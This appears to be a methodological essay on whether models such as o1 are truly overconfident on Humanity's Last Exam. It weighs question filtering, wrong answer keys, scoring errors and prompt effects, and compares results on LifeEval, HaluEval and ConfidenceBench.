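| The model failed by bad luck | It succeeds on later attempts about as often as it stated | Sample each question many times and compare confidence with the success rate | A success rate far below the stated confidence |
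| The answer key is wrong | Many confident answers are right | Have experts audit the key without seeing model answers, and report a range | A large gap even at the top of the range for key errors |
| The prompt draws out high numbers | Another wording gives much lower confidence | Vary the prompt and state the base rate | High confidence under every neutral wording |
| The model's percentages run too high by a fixed amount | One correction works everywhere | Fit a correction on half the questions, then test it on the other half and on another benchmark | A correction that fails on the other benchmark |

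### Testing the filter

The most useful missing data are the questions that HLE's filter removed. A random sample of 1,000 attempts would be enough. If o1 got 60% of them right, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so an evaluator could easily distinguish a calibrated mean confidence of 60% from the 93% that o1 stated on HLE.

That sample wouldn't be completely neutral, because contributors wrote the questions to defeat models. A better design would also ask some of the same experts to write questions without running any model. Comparing the two sets would separate the effect of writing against a model from the effect of discarding the questions it answered correctly.

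HLE-Rolling, the fork that Phan and colleagues keep updating, can't serve as the comparison. Its maintainers correct faulty questions, which should lower an overconfident model's calibration error, but they also replace easy questions with harder ones, which should raise it. If a model's error changed between the two versions, we couldn't tell which revision caused the change.

Evaluating models that were not used to filter the questions is a weaker test, because models share mistakes. Suppose a calibrated model always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If it is tested only on questions another model got wrong, and it also gets half of those wrong, its accuracy falls to 50% and it looks overconfident by 30 percentage points. The evaluator therefore needs the unfiltered questions to measure how many mistakes the two models share.

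Newer models may also have seen HLE's public questions in training. Phan and colleagues keep a private set to check for this, but private questions that passed the same filter can't show how a model performs on unfiltered questions.

### Testing luck

Repeated sampling shows how often a model solves each question. Han and colleagues ruled it out because of its cost, but sampling a subset of the questions would be affordable. Ten attempts at each of 500 questions would produce 5,000 replies, as many as two full runs of HLE.

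Some of the data may already exist. Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* ran every model five times on each question but published only the average accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6's 39% could mean that it always solves the same 39% of the questions, or that it solves each question 39% of the time. In the second case, the model couldn't predict before starting which questions it would get right, and the correct estimate would be 39% for every question.

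The success rate is the right comparison only for confidence that a model states before it starts working, which is the first of the two numbers that Finlay and colleagues train models to give. On HLE, models state their confidence after answering, so an evaluator should also ask for it before the reasoning.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, suggests that models have only a coarse sense of their chances of success. The models rated the difficulty of each task. They recognised the very hardest tasks as hard, but on the rest their ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. The same may not be true of their stated confidence.

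Repeated sampling alone can't detect a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the same right answer ten times would score zero out of ten. Questions where a model repeats one answer and scores zero are worth sending to auditors, mixed with randomly chosen ones so that the auditors can't guess why they received them.

### Testing the marks

Before paying for an audit, an evaluator should score the stored replies again with a different method, because a faulty scoring program can make accuracy look far too low. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, five small models averaged 79.6% accuracy. When the prompt asked them to reason step by step, their measured accuracy fell to 14.2% because the scoring program read only the first character of each reply.

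The models hadn't become worse, since accuracy rose to 75.5% when the researchers searched the same replies for the final answer, and to 80.8% when they had each model add a single letter after its stored reasoning. A model with 90% confidence would have looked 76 points overconfident under the faulty marking, but only about 15 points after the first repair and 9 after the second. HLE's judge reads the whole reply, so it is unlikely to make this mistake.

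In a blind audit of the answer key, two experts would each solve a question without seeing the reference answer or any model's answer, and a third would settle disagreements. The evaluator would then compare the experts' answer with the key and the stored replies to find wrong keys and correct answers that the judge rejected. A random sample of 200 questions would estimate an error rate of 26% to within about 6 percentage points. The Alibaba team's experts saw model answers during the repairs, so their audit wasn't blind.

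The result should be a range, because experts can't settle every question. The Alibaba team left 689 questions, or 27.6% of HLE, uncertain. After the repairs, Grok 4.1 had 29.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 63, so its mean confidence was about 92%. If every uncertain question had a wrong answer key and Grok had answered all of them correctly, its accuracy would be 56.6%, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy would be about 35 points. The uncertain questions alone therefore make the range about 35 to 63 points.

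Auditing 100 of the uncertain questions would considerably narrow the range for Grok's gap. If 30 of them had wrong answer keys, the share among all 689 would be between about 21% and 39%. Wrong keys could then add at most 11 points to Grok's accuracy, and its gap would be between 52 and 63 points.

### Testing the prompt and the correction

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend asking for confidence in at least two ways that differ in scale, grammatical mood and output format. For a benchmark with near-zero accuracy, it would also help to add one prompt that states the model's true success rate, such as 8%, and another that states a false one, such as 60%. If the model's mean confidence follows the stated number, the model is copying it. If the AUROC is the same under both prompts, the model's ranking of its answers doesn't depend on the number.

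A correction to a model's stated confidence is easy to fit at low accuracy. Half of HLE has 1,250 questions, of which o1 would get about 100 right. Replacing every stated confidence of 93% with the accuracy on that half would bring the average confidence to within about 2 points of the accuracy on the other half. But both halves share the same question filter, answer key and prompt, so this result would show only that the error is stable, not whether it comes from overconfidence or from these artifacts.

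The test becomes informative on the other benchmark. If o1 also wrote 93% on a benchmark where it got 60% right, the corrected confidence of 8% would be 52 points too low, so the same 93% would correspond to different accuracies on different benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator from MMLU-Pro failed in this way on HLE, with an ECE of 50 points.

Training may transfer better than a correction applied afterwards. Finlay and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the best ECE and Brier score on two datasets outside mathematics, GPQA (expert science questions) and TriviaQA.

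### LifeEval: a test where the true probability is known

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, the set of questions about age at death, so that they could calculate each answer's chance of being right. Each prompt gives a person's sex, an age they have already reached and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years for the guess.

The true probability comes from life tables, which give the risk of dying at each age. The US Social Security Administration publishes them. For a guess k and a margin of r years:

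Chance of being right = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

S_i is the probability that the person lives to age i, given their current age, and q_i is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. A guess therefore gets a probability such as 12% as its score instead of being marked right or wrong, so luck doesn't affect the score. The questions cover combinations of sex, age and margin, and were not selected based on which ones a model failed.

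There is also practically no key error, though the tables are imperfect because they hold death rates at their 2022 levels. A model whose estimates account for future medical improvements could reasonably differ slightly from them.

On the hardest questions, which had a margin of one year, models stated 34.2% confidence and had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and had a 92.0% chance. The gap of about 25 points on the hard questions arose with no question filter, almost no errors in the answer key, and a prompt that asked for an honest probability.

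Reasoning models did much better than chat models.

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE (points) | 3.7 | 15.0 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed well and differed mainly in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by 0.996 points per point of difficulty, so its confidence hardly responded to the margin. DeepSeek-R1's rose by 0.053. The groups don't separate perfectly, since the overconfidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues count as a chat model, rose by 0.19.

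Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from remembering the tables. A model that recalls the table can look up the probability without judging its own knowledge. A check using Claude Sonnet 4 found strong evidence of recall in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But memory can't explain the whole advantage, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence of recall in only one reply, and its overconfidence rose by just 0.18 points per point of difficulty.

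### What does regression to the mean still explain?

Regression to the mean is the tendency of noisy estimates to land closer to the average than the true values do. Michael and colleagues consider it the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. LifeEval rules out one version of this explanation, in which models know the true probability but write it down with random errors. Those errors would average out at each margin, because the researchers group answers by true difficulty, not stated confidence. The only exception is at the ends of the scale, where a model can't write less than 0%.

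Another version of the artifact explanation is still possible. A model that is unsure how hard a question is would sensibly state a confidence closer to its usual success rate. It would then be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but calibrated on average. The reasoning models fit this pattern, with mean confidence within one percentage point of their mean chance of being right. The chat models don't, because they were 14 percentage points too confident on average.

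The fitted lines also give a rough estimate of each group's overconfidence with the one-year margin, about 7 points for the reasoning models and 48 for the chat models. The chat-model estimate is probably too high, because together the lines imply an average of 29 points across all eleven models, and the published average is 25.

Uncertainty about difficulty is also a weaker excuse in LifeEval than in HLE, because the prompt states the margin.

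### Other designs without a filter

Michael and colleagues used two more question sets that avoid HLE's filter. On logic problems from the law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 85.6% confidence and got 36.0% right, a gap of almost 50 points. Xu and colleagues found a very similar result for GPT-4o on expert chemistry, with 83.5% confidence and 35.0% accuracy. The logic result covers only 86 questions, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points. But the test was written for people, so a filter against GPT-4o can't explain the gap.

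The other set, HaluEval, holds accuracy constant. The prompt gives a model a question and an answer, presents the answer as the model's own, and asks how likely the answer is to be right. About half of the answers are deliberately false, so accuracy is 52.1% for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 95.7% confidence on average and o3 stated 53.8%. Neither the difficulty of the questions nor the models' own mistakes can explain that difference.

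Claude Sonnet 4 was more than 43 points overconfident on HaluEval but 4 points underconfident on LifeEval. A model can therefore be genuinely overconfident on one kind of task and not on another, so no single benchmark can show how overconfident it is in general.

### ConfidenceBench and its random baseline

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. The first author wrote the questions without help from a language model. They cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that the model can't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

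The benchmark uses the Brier score, which rewards stating probabilities that match one's actual beliefs. The random baseline of 0.1875 is the expected score from picking an option at random and always stating 25% confidence.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random baseline of 0.1875. But a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% also does worse, at 0.24, even though it is perfectly calibrated. A fairer baseline for overconfidence is the score a model would get by always stating its own accuracy A, which is A × (1 − A).

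| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Score for always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse than the constant answer. Its ECE was also by far the highest, at 34 points.

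On the unknowable questions, most models stated about 25% confidence, and even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident. Models can evidently state low confidence when a question is obviously unanswerable. But the prompt told them that 25 means a random guess, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues didn't test a version without that sentence, so either the questions or the prompt could have produced the low numbers.

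They also treat refusals more carefully than HLE does. They count a reply without a usable answer as a random guess with 25% confidence, whereas HLE's judge would record 100% if the reply gave no number. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions, so recording 100% for those replies would have raised its mean confidence by 14 points.

### Accounting for o1's 85 points

o1 stated 93% confidence on HLE and got 8.0% right, a gap of 85 points. The estimates and limits for each artifact give a sense of scale:

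- Bins can't change the gap, and they move the RMS error by only a few points.
- Replies without a percentage would add 0.7 points if one reply in ten lacked a number.
- Neutral rewording might move the gap by up to 10 points in either direction, if o1 responds like the small models that researchers have tested.
- Wrong answer keys probably account for about 10 points, and for at most 30 if 30% of the keys are wrong.
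- The filter could account for up to 76 points, because a calibrated o1 could have averaged at most about 84% on HLE if the logged attempts are the whole pool.

The largest of these figures add up to more than 116 points, so they can't simply be summed. The effects of wrong answer keys and filtering overlap. If o1 confidently gives the right answer to a question whose key is wrong, that answer can count either as a right answer marked wrong or as a confident mistake that the filter kept, but not as both.

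The effects of selection and wrong answer keys can be combined. If correcting the keys raised o1's accuracy from 8% to 18% on the 13,000 questions that stumped the models, it would be wrong on 10,660 of them. With at most 57,000 right answers elsewhere in the pool, a calibrated o1 could average 57,000 / 67,660, or 84%, confidence on those mistakes. If it were 100% confident in its right answers to the 13,000 questions, its mean confidence on the whole set could be 0.82 × 84 + 0.18 × 100, or about 87%. Correcting the keys would by itself close 10 points of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it lowers the part that selection leaves unexplained by only 3 points, from 9 to 6.

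The table splits the 85 points under different assumptions. The middle case assumes that o1 would get 60% of the whole pool right and that its calibrated confidence would have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points. The formula for a calibrated model's mistakes then gives a mean confidence of 50% on wrong answers, and the mean on right answers is 67%. If HLE kept typical mistakes, mean confidence on HLE would be about 53%.

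| Assumptions | Wrong keys | Filter | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither artifact | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Key correction of 10 points only | 10 | 0 | 75 |
| Middle case, key correction of 10 points | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| Filter at its limit, sound keys | 0 | 76 | 9 |
| Filter at its limit, key correction of 10 points | 10 | 69 | 6 |
| Filter at its limit, key correction of 30 points | 30 | 54 | 1 |

Genuine overconfidence or the wording of the prompt must explain the leftover. If another neutral wording moved o1's confidence by 10 points, the leftover in the middle case would be between 30 and 50.

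The rows with the filter at its limit are unlikely, because that limit favors o1. The middle case is more plausible, but its two main inputs, 60% accuracy and a 20-point spread, are guesses. Running o1 on a sample of the unfiltered questions would measure both, so that is the most valuable test for this model.

### What a benchmark report should publish

Most of these figures cost nothing extra once an evaluator has run the benchmark. The examples are for o1 on HLE.

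- Accuracy with its margin of error, which is 8.0% plus or minus 1.1 points.
- Mean stated confidence and the signed gap, 93% and 85 points. Readers can then check that the RMS error isn't smaller than the gap.
- The distribution of confidence, separately for right and wrong answers, and the number of replies without a percentage. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* plots the confidence of every wrong answer, and only 15 of 167 were below 50%.
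- The RMS errors of simple baselines. With HLE's bins, these would be about 3 for always stating 8%, 8 for always stating 0%, and 51 for random numbers.
- AUROC with an interval, for multiple-choice and short-answer questions separately. With o1's 200 right answers, the margin for the whole set would be about 0.04.
- A range for errors in the answer key. If up to 30% of the keys are wrong, o1's gap is between 55 and 85 points.
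- The exact prompt, the result under a second wording, and the stored replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend storing the full text so that others can mark it again.
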